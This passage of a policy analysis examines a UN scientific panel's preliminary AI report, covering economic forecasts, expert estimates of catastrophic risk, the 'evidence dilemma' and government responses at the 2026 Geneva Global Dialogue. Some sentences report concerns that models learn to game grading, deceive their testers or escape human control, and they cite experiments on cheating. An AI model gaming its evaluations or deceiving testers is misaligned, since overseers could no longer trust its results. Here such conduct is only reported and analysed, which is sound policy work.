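The Panel writes that economic forecasts "span an order of magnitude". At the low end, it cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.71% over ten years. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could raise the world's output by 7% over a decade. The second figure is about ten times the first, although it measures output rather than productivity.

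The full range is much wider. In a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI eventually automates all work and output rises roughly tenfold. Wages fall sharply once machines do more than about 80% of tasks, and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. The scenario describes what would follow from full automation and is not a prediction that it will happen.

The Panel cites *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), in which Karger and colleagues questioned economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The Panel's text says the median forecast is that AI will contribute about 1.2% a year to American productivity growth by 2030, but its footnote describes the same 1.2% as total productivity growth. If the footnote is right, and productivity would have grown by 0.8% a year without AI,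 for example, AI's contribution would be only 0.4 percentage points. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median forecast rises to between 1.9% and 2.0%.

Karger and colleagues also separated two reasons for disagreement:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

The variation in experts' forecasts has two parts. The first is how much experts differ even when they assume the same AI progress, and the second is how much their average forecast changes with the pace of progress. The Panel says the first is by far the larger. At the launch, however, Bengio told reporters that economists typically disagree because they have different pictures of where AI is going. The Panel's own source suggests that they would still disagree if they knew exactly what AI could do in 2030, because they don't agree on how companies and workers will respond.

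### Estimates of catastrophic risk

The Panel gives no probability for a catastrophe and cites no survey that does. Part of its outlook on AI's future draws on a project that consulted more than 270 AI researchers from 36 countries. The Panel divides that outlook into "short-term", "medium-term" and "long-term" developments without giving years, so nobody will be able to check whether the outlook was right.

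Some experts are far more specific. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The experiments on cheating support the claim that models are learning to do this, but provide much less evidence about whether such behaviour would lead to a takeover. "High" is also ambiguous, since it could mean 10% to one listener and 60% to another.

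Surveys show that opinions vary widely, although the best-known surveys predate the panel's warning. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, a gap that hardly narrowed after months of debate.

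These numbers are not directly comparable with Christiano's statement because the outcomes and deadlines differ. The respondents also answered before today's agents existed, and many may have changed their minds since. Experts have sometimes underestimated AI capabilities, and the Panel notes that AI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many of them had predicted. But underestimating progress in mathematics does not show whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

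Bengio said at the launch that he was "agnostic" about whether AI would soon start to improve itself rapidly. He called this one of several plausible scenarios and said that the world was not ready for it. That is a reasonable position for the chair of a panel whose members disagree, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know whether the members think the risk is nearer 0.4% or 40%. For its 2027 report, the Panel could ask all 40 members to estimate anonymously how likely a few clearly defined outcomes are, and publish the full range of answers. Readers could then see whether the agreed text really reflects the minimum level of concern among members.

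## The argument for acting before the evidence is complete

If governments wait until economists agree about AI and jobs, or until experts agree about the risk of catastrophe, they may wait for many years. The Panel calls this problem the evidence dilemma. In the preliminary report on the United Nations site, it writes that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but that once the evidence exists "it might be too late". Written out as an argument, this becomes:

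1. Governments need evidence to make good rules for AI.
2. Evidence about a system's effects arrives after developers have built and released it.
3. Some of the harms cannot be reversed.
4. So a government that waits for full evidence may act too late.

This shows that waiting is risky, but it doesn't yet show that governments should act now, because acting on poor evidence is risky too. For that, the argument needs another premise:

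5. Acting now, and perhaps wrongly, will probably cost less than acting too late.

The Panel's summary mentions only the danger of acting too late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how acting early can entrench measures that don't work and how waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm. Maria Ressa said much the same at the launch, according to the United Nations transcript.

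### Where the idea comes from

This problem long predates today's AI. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) called it the "dilemma of control". He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. By then, people's lives and businesses' profits depend on the technology.

*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as more or less a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to lag behind technology. The two are related, but faster lawmaking would largely solve the pacing problem without resolving the dilemma. A parliament that could pass a law in a day still wouldn't know early on what to prohibit, and would still face powerful opposition later.

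The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) already used the phrase "evidence dilemma" and described two ways to handle the problem. One is to agree in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears. The other is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, so that missing evidence delays the release rather than regulation.

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his remedies. He did not expect better predictions to solve the problem, so he recommended measures such as keeping several technical options open, making decisions easy to correct and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched. For example, a hospital that can switch between AI suppliers can drop a bad one much more easily. It would also have lost less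 in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

### Testing the first three premises

Good rules need some evidence, but it does not have to be complete. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests Collingridge's dilemma against several decades of experience. It finds that civil aviation and nuclear power became very safe even though nobody could calculate their risks precisely. Engineers added several layers of protection so that one failure would not lead to disaster. The facilities were also few and run by competent organisations, and almost everyone accepted the need for strict control.

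Frontier AI has some of these advantages, since only a few companies can build the strongest models. But strict control has much less political support, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no limit on how many people can run it. The article also lists AI among "weakly defined" technologies, meaning that one name covers so many activities that rules easily cover too much or too little. Governments can therefore require general safeguards with fairly little evidence, but they need better evidence to write precise rules.

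Evidence of harm arrives late, but the delay depends on the type of harm. Employment studies can take more than a year, while a maintainer can confirm a software flaw within days. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* adds that a new technology's consequences may be known early on, but only to the people developing it. This describes frontier AI well, because companies run the safety tests and hold the records of use. Making companies disclose what they have could therefore remove part of the delay, though it won't help with effects that nobody has measured.

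**Some harms are irreversible.** Nobody can undo a death or recall a model's weights after publication. Dependence on AI can be reversed, but this becomes harder as use grows. According to the Panel, the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026, and over a billion people use conversational AI every week. The American government stopped access to Fable 5 three days after its launch. Doing so would have been far harder if hospitals and banks had relied on the model for two years.

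However, governments have often acted late and still caught up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars, which manufacturers sold by the million before anyone made them clean up the exhaust. It adds that this pattern counts as success only if nature doesn't collapse in the meantime. Late rules would also work for many AI harms, such as unfair hiring software, though people would be harmed during the delay. The case for acting early is much stronger for engineered pandemics and loss of control.

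### What it costs to be wrong

A simple calculation shows what the premise about costs requires. Let p be the probability that a danger is real and H the harm it would do. Let e be the share of that harm that a measure would prevent if adopted now but not if adopted later, and C the measure's full cost, including lost benefits. Acting now is then worthwhile if

p × e × H > C

If e is one half, a measure that costs a thousandth of the harm is worthwhile when the probability of the danger is above 0.2%, and one that costs a tenth of the harm is worthwhile when it is above 20%. Expert estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to tens of per cent, so the disagreement matters much more for expensive measures than for cheap ones. A government can start with the cheap ones without deciding which experts are right.

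The formula shouldn't be taken too literally. Nordström (2021) argues in *AI under great uncertainty* that people making public decisions about AI may not have identified all the consequences and options, let alone their probabilities. A large enough H would also justify almost anything, including opposite policies. For example, someone could argue for banning a powerful model because it might help start a pandemic, or for rushing it out because it might help stop one.

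Early rules can do harm. They can be badly designed, as the first draft of the EU's AI Act was in its treatment of general-purpose models. They can also protect large firms, because the same audit takes a much bigger share of a small rival's revenue. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a historical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

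Precaution can also lead to deaths. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites a projection of about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from the Chernobyl disaster, and an estimate that pollution from American coal power killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. If fear of nuclear accidents kept coal plants running, it probably did more harm than good. Similarly, if a rule delays a treatment that AI helped discover, patients may die waiting for it, which is also an irreversible harm.

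Precautions with AI have sometimes had much smaller drawbacks. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The later laboratory trial with novices suggests that the safeguards may have been unnecessary at the time, though it did not settle the question. The safeguards presumably frustrated some legitimate biologists, but the companies could have relaxed them at any time. Adding them also gave the companies practice before much stronger models arrived.

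### Measures that produce evidence

Some measures make the dilemma less severe. If companies must report serious incidents and let outsiders test their models, governments learn more about the risks while they wait. A government can also drop a reporting duty fairly easily if the reports prove useless. In their Knight essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that both sides of the debate support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

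Neither of these measures would reliably prevent a sudden catastrophe, and neither does much good unless someone has the authority to act on the results.

A pause can also be reversed. In the early 1970s, scientists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because a few experts feared that a modified organism could spread catastrophically. After assessing the risk, they resumed the work under stricter laboratory safety rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a probable success but concedes that the scientists may simply have been lucky. A similar pause would be harder to achieve with AI. The scientists belonged to a small community that depended heavily on public money, while private companies build most frontier models and compete to release them.

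Reversibility is a particularly useful test for open-weight models because a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Delaying publication by a few months for testing is reversible, so it leaves more options than either immediate release or a permanent ban. The delay still has drawbacks, especially for countries that rely on open-weight models to avoid dependence on foreign companies.

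### Policies for a plateau and for rapid growth

At the launch, Bengio said that governments should make decisions that hold up in any plausible scenario. In one scenario he described, AI progress soon plateaus and inequality between countries falls because the rest of the world can catch up. In another, progress continues exponentially and the gap probably widens. The table applies his test to several policies.

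| Policy | If progress reaches a plateau | If rapid growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Still useful, because today's models already cause harm | Gives some early warning, but not of a sudden catastrophe |
| Outside testing | Gets easier as tests stay useful for longer | Matters more, but testers may struggle to keep up |
| Stronger cyberdefences and checks on DNA orders | Useful even against attackers who don't use AI | Useful, but attackers may improve faster |
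| Computing power and training for poorer countries | Helps them catch up | Leaves them behind, but better able to check foreign models |
| A licence for every powerful model | Mostly adds cost and protects existing firms | May stop a dangerous release |
| No new rules | Leaves existing harms to general law | Leaves release decisions to companies or improvised orders |

The first four policies hold up reasonably well in both scenarios. Licensing makes most sense if growth is rapid, and having no new rules makes most sense if it plateaus. A government can reduce the risk of licensing by passing the law now but applying it only to models that show specified dangerous abilities in tests. Few models will need a licence if progress stalls, and if it doesn't, the government won't have to start writing a law during an emergency.

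This approach depends on good tests, which regulators lack. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the licence requirement never takes effect. A cautious government could set the threshold low and raise it as the tests improve.

A robust policy can also treat some scenarios as more likely than others. Measurements of AI capabilities since July 2026 show no sign of a plateau, so it makes sense to prepare more for continued growth. Bengio's test mainly rules out policies that would be disastrous if growth did not continue as expected.

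### Is the pace of institutions what matters?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that much of the debate pays too little attention to what happens after a new capability appears. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. All three also contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes the evidence dilemma.

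Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe, where many people would conclude that AI won't change much. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars that they say are safer than human drivers.

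If they are right, governments have more time than the capability charts suggest, at least for effects that depend on widespread adoption. The small effects on total employment so far fit this view. So do their own tests of AI agents on open-ended research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Slow adoption by institutions would give researchers time to collect evidence before the largest economic effects arrive.

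This reasoning doesn't apply to attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company and can use a new model on the day it is released. Kapoor and Narayanan's answer is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend helping schools, hospitals and power grids find security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, while restrictions on frontier models delay the spread of similar abilities by a few months at most.

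A few months can be valuable, though. Mozilla used its early access to Claude Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of security bugs in Firefox. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, so restriction and resilience can work together. They object mainly to what they call extraordinary interventions, which tend to act on anticipated harm, burden people who didn't cause it and bypass normal lawmaking, as the American order against Fable 5 did.

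Institutions may also be quick to adopt AI and slow to protect themselves. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operations of American critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. In that case, slow institutional change makes things worse. It also hinders resilience, which needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government is bad at this.

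Resilience probably deserves more attention than it gets, and it is a good response to cyberattacks, fraud and disruption at work. It is less convincing as the main defence against an engineered pandemic or loss of control over AI, where recovery may be impossible. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad portfolio of defences, but they don't show that resilience should be central to it for every risk.

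### Can the Panel keep facts and preferences apart?

The Panel sets out the dilemma but leaves governments to decide how to resolve it. Its mandate rules out recommendations, and Bengio wants to keep truth and preferences apart. Ressa gave a more practical reason, which is that a report without prescriptions is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Guterres holds a political office and can make recommendations. According to the United Nations transcript, he argued on 1 July that governments and the public will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps advancing without common rules. He told governments not to wait because he judged that losing this influence would be worse than making some early mistakes.

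In principle, the distinction between questions of fact and questions of preference is sound. The probability that a model helps someone make a weapon is a factual question, even if nobody knows the answer. How much economic growth a country should give up to reduce that probability is a question of preference, on which scientists have no special authority.

Preferences also affect how scientists present facts. When researchers report "no significant difference", they use a standard designed to limit false alarms, which can leave a small study with a high chance of missing a real danger. That standard may suit a journal better than a biosecurity agency. Gulf Times' *A precautionary approach to artificial intelligence* cites Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz's description of "post-normal" science, in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". AI fits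 that description, and under those conditions even the choice of which risks to study first depends partly on values.

The Panel sometimes goes beyond its evidence. It says that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it, which is a judgment that depends on what one values. It also says that most of the instruments governments need already exist, which is more than it knows, because it lists the effectiveness of those instruments as an evidence gap.

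An AFP journalist asked whether the Panel's restraint would make it ineffective, since climate scientists had spent decades describing a problem without getting enough action. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and that he and other members take part in policy debates outside the Panel. The UN has therefore separated the job of assessing evidence from the job of debating policy, though some people do both. The separation is still useful because readers can reject Bengio's political views without rejecting the Panel's evidence.

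The Panel could be more useful to governments, without recommending anything, by describing what different aims would require. For example, it could say that a government wanting the option of withdrawing a model has to decide before the developer publishes the weights. It could also estimate how much longer testing would take to provide more certainty, and leave governments to decide whether the delay is worth it.

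## How governments responded to the warning

The Panel handed its findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Several governments praised the preliminary report, but most speakers did not mention it. The United States, which produces the most notable models, had voted against the Panel five months earlier. Nearly all the international steps that followed, up to December 2026, were voluntary.

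### The vote on the Panel's members

When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February, the United States objected on grounds of sovereignty. According to the United Nations, the US representative said the UN should keep to "core missions" such as peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything or even recommend regulation, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what other governments might do with its findings.

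The United States did not force a vote in August 2025, when the General Assembly created the Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that a month later, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue, the United States declared its opposition to all multilateral AI governance initiatives.

Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained from the vote on the appointments because it had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The UN's record includes no explanation for Paraguay's vote against the appointments or Tunisia's abstention.

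America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). But the 117 countries in favour made up only about three fifths of the UN's 193 members, and 72 members did not vote. Countries miss votes for many reasons, so their absence is weak evidence of quiet opposition.

Some supporters attached conditions. Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The preliminary report did not include these procedures, which is one reason the researchers at Umeå University later questioned the Panel's independence. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and govern AI) as a core issue.

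### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures, with over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. The higher participant count probably includes everyone who registered, because Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the meeting's co-chairs, gave 4,200 as the number of registrations.

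Each country had three minutes to speak, or five if it sent a head of state or government, and then the microphone went off. The American speech and the one for the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, both ended mid-sentence. Countries could not negotiate in this format, and the organisers did not intend them to. The General Assembly had set up the Dialogue for discussion, with no decisions to make, although India's minister called it "a deciding forum".

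The Panel's presentation took up much of the first morning. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Bengio said that AI progress showed no sign of slowing down and that governments and the public "need to wake up". Ressa asked ministers not to wait for "certainty that will not arrive in time to matter", and the presentation ended with the words "Please act."

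The preliminary report describes the evidence dilemma and leaves the choice to governments. But in closing the Dialogue, Tammsaar said that the Panel had "asked us not to wait for certainty before acting". This attributed to the Panel a recommendation that it has no mandate to make, and a government that dislikes the advice could use this as an excuse to dismiss the evidence.

Seven members of the Panel then presented the findings by subject. Most kept closer to the text and spent some time on what researchers don't know. Loreto Bravo, who presented the economic findings, said the report does not conclude that AI will cause mass unemployment. She also repeated the contrast between young American workers and Denmark, although the revised Danish study had removed most of the difference in March.

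Ressa described the case of the 14-year-old boy who died after months of talking to a chatbot, and said it had been settled this year. A settlement may help the family, but it means no court will rule on the chatbot's role.

Guterres gave his own account of the report before the Panel spoke, saying that the science contained warnings about speed, power and truth. To illustrate speed, he said that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two, a comparison that measures adoption rather than capability. His call for common safety baselines and evaluation methods for frontier systems was closer to the Panel's main warning.

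The President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, answered the American objection without naming the United States. She told anyone who doubted the UN's mandate to look at its Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems.

### What governments took from the report

In the transcripts of the two government sessions, 10 of the 56 speakers mentioned the Panel or its report. Two of the 10 spoke for groups of countries, the EU with 27 members and the Group of 77 with more than 130. The other 46 speakers did not necessarily reject the findings, since the report was five days old and some ministers had probably brought speeches written earlier. The United Arab Emirates' minister did not mention the Panel in Geneva, although the country had earlier told the Panel's co-chairs that countries were "greatly in need of more neutral,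 accurate information", according to the UAE Mission to the UN.

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the report confirmed concerns that developing countries had raised throughout the process. These were the concentration of computing power, data, models and expertise, and the risk that AI will deepen inequality without investment in poorer countries. The group asked for financing, technology transfer and stronger institutions, but did not mention models that deceive their testers. Lesotho also welcomed the report and concluded from it that government policy will determine whether AI widens existing inequalities.

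Many other developing countries made the same demands without citing the report. Indonesia's minister summed up the country's position as "capacity before compliance". Pakistan's minister said that inclusion without investment is "an empty promise". The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). Malawi's minister described a more painful form of the evidence dilemma. He said his country lacks the money, electricity and experts for proper AI governance, so it must "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind".

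This emphasis predates the report. Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments were therefore most receptive to the finding about concentration. Their reading was fair, since the report covers concentration at length, but extra computing power alone would do little to address its main warning.

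European speakers paid more attention to safety. Spain's minister said that governments had a very narrow window of opportunity and needed independent ways to evaluate AI. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, said it placed "particular importance" on the Panel's work, and the EU's written statement asked for a credible scientific baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". Germany, a donor to the Panel, didn't mention it, but announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, one of the few concrete plans in either session that addressed the weakness of testing.

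A few countries wanted binding international rules. Luxembourg's prime minister, who thanked the Panel for its report, said governments must be ready to adopt such rules where voluntary principles fall short. Eswatini wanted enforceable national and international frameworks. Algeria called for a global agreement, and Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work for a study of a global AI treaty. None of the four builds frontier models, so a treaty would protect them without requiring them to restrain a leading developer of their own.

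### The Co-Chairs' Summary

The Dialogue produced no negotiated text. Its main written result is a summary by Tammsaar and the other co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, which binds nobody. It describes four areas of "emerging convergence", as listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
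- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must count at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would object to these points, and they would have been just as true a year earlier. None of them includes the Panel's main warning. Tammsaar had repeated that warning in his closing speech, in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, so the co-chairs had heard it. They may have left it out of the areas of convergence because too few governments had spoken about it, or because some would have disagreed.

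### Influence where frontier models are built

The preliminary report has no legal force, so it matters only to governments and companies that choose to use it. In Geneva the United States showed no sign of doing so. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, whose speech did not mention the Panel or its report.

Strickland did agree with one of the Panel's findings. She said that industry is "intimately aware" of the state and direction of AI development and that "Government is not". The Panel sees this as a weakness in oversight, but Strickland concluded from it that voluntary cooperation between government and companies is the only approach to AI security agile enough to work. Her conclusion was odd, given that her government had issued an order against Fable 5 less than a month earlier.

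American officials also need the report less than most. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Officials with this access can learn things about new models that a survey of published research would not include. The report is more useful to countries that have only public information, but those countries have little power over the developers.

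China voted for the Panel, and one of the Panel's Chinese members presented the findings on governance in Geneva. China's industry minister promoted open-source models and called the UN the primary channel for global AI governance, but he didn't mention the report either. Scientific reports may still influence Chinese rules. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, unnamed participants said that Chinese AI law contains risk categories from the *International AI Safety Report*.

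The Panel's findings can also reach American developers through the EU, which can use them when it enforces the AI Act. Some companies may also learn of them directly from the Panel members they employ.

Countries that support the Panel are in a poor position to press Washington to take it seriously. In June the United States brought ten new partners into Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. They included the EU and Germany, as well as El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, and Costa Rica, which helped steer the Panel's founding resolution through the Assembly. According to Tanner and colleagues, many signatories now want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models.

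### Steps after the report

Several international initiatives appeared around the time of the report or soon after it, but most had other origins.

| Step | Connection with the report | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Good Global Commission, 1 or 2 July | Launched at the same time, so too early to be a response | Taking part in meetings |
| AI Child Safety Pledge, 6 July | Guterres proposed it in the speech that introduced the report | Voluntary promises by companies |
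| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | China proposed it in 2025 | Founding a new organisation, for 29 countries |
| Global Fund for AI | The Panel says it "may help" | Nothing yet; contributions would be voluntary |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Came five months later and shares some of its concerns | Nothing yet |

The Chinese news outlet 财联社 reports in *联合国专家组警告：AI发展速度已超越科学认知和监管能力* (2026) that political and technology leaders announced the commission on 1 July, with support from the UN's digital agency, because of growing worries about AI's risks. Tanner and colleagues date the launch to 2 July and describe a different purpose. The commission has about 44 members, including the presidents of several countries and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. At its first meeting, on 8 July, it made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority.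 It will not do much about AI's risks if it keeps that priority, but it does give the UN direct contact with American companies, even though the US government wants the UN to stay out of AI.

Guterres asked companies to pledge not to offer children any AI system without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. They would also pledge to prevent their systems from generating sexual images of children and to connect any child in distress to a human being. These commitments are clear enough for outsiders to check, which is unusual for such pledges. Guterres named no company that had signed. He also repeated an appeal from June, before the report came out, for AI companies to publish their water use, land use and carbon emissions.

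Ten days after the Dialogue, China opened its World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Guterres addressed the opening ceremony on 17 July (McNeil). At the conference, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The agreement is more binding than a pledge, but it doesn't require anyone to test or restrict a model. Participants in a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments. China says the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, but it is also building an alternative that it can shape more easily.

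Guterres told the Dialogue that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported the fund, but no speaker in the government sessions pledged any money. Guterres compared public spending on AI capacity in developing countries with private investment in AI infrastructure, which he put at almost half a trillion dollars in the previous year. Johnson's UN news story, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, misstated this figure as $500 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to find donors.

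A related network of training centres has made more progress, perhaps because it needs less money. More than 20 countries had nominated centres by July, and the centres had drafted a framework for working together. They plan to share expertise, data and computing power, and to help countries write national AI strategies.

In July, participants in the same meeting doubted that the General Assembly's autumn session would produce anything substantial unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. A procedural step followed on 16 October, when the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the next Dialogue.

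In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. The preliminary report does not say that such a point is near. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

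The G20 is a promising place for an agreement because its members include the United States, China and the EU, so the agreement would cover almost every frontier developer. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations don't bind members. The United States would have to accept independent checks that it has so far preferred to arrange with companies itself. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). Slow talks could therefore leave Britain without either international principles or its own law.

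### What is due before May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report will inform it. The Panel has ten months between its preliminary report and the Dialogue, enough time for the outside review that the preliminary report lacked. Mila says the Panel will consult more widely and work with other scientists in the meantime.

The Panel also plans three thematic briefs before then, on AI and the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work. The brief on governance instruments could be the most valuable, because it would address one of the Panel's own evidence gaps. None covers AI capabilities, so governments that rely on the Panel will have only the old figures until the annual report appears. If METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the time horizon of AI agents will grow about sevenfold between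 the preliminary report and the New York meeting.

Tammsaar asked governments to bring "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" to New York instead of restated principles. Gill's digital office will organise the New York meeting, taking over from the ITU and UNESCO. The UN will review the Global Digital Compact at about the same time, and Switzerland will host a separate AI summit in Geneva from 21 June.

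The New York meeting may also be the last. Participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the General Assembly has so far authorised no Dialogue after it, although the Panel's members serve until February 2029. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, the Panel will have no dedicated meeting at which to present its later evidence.
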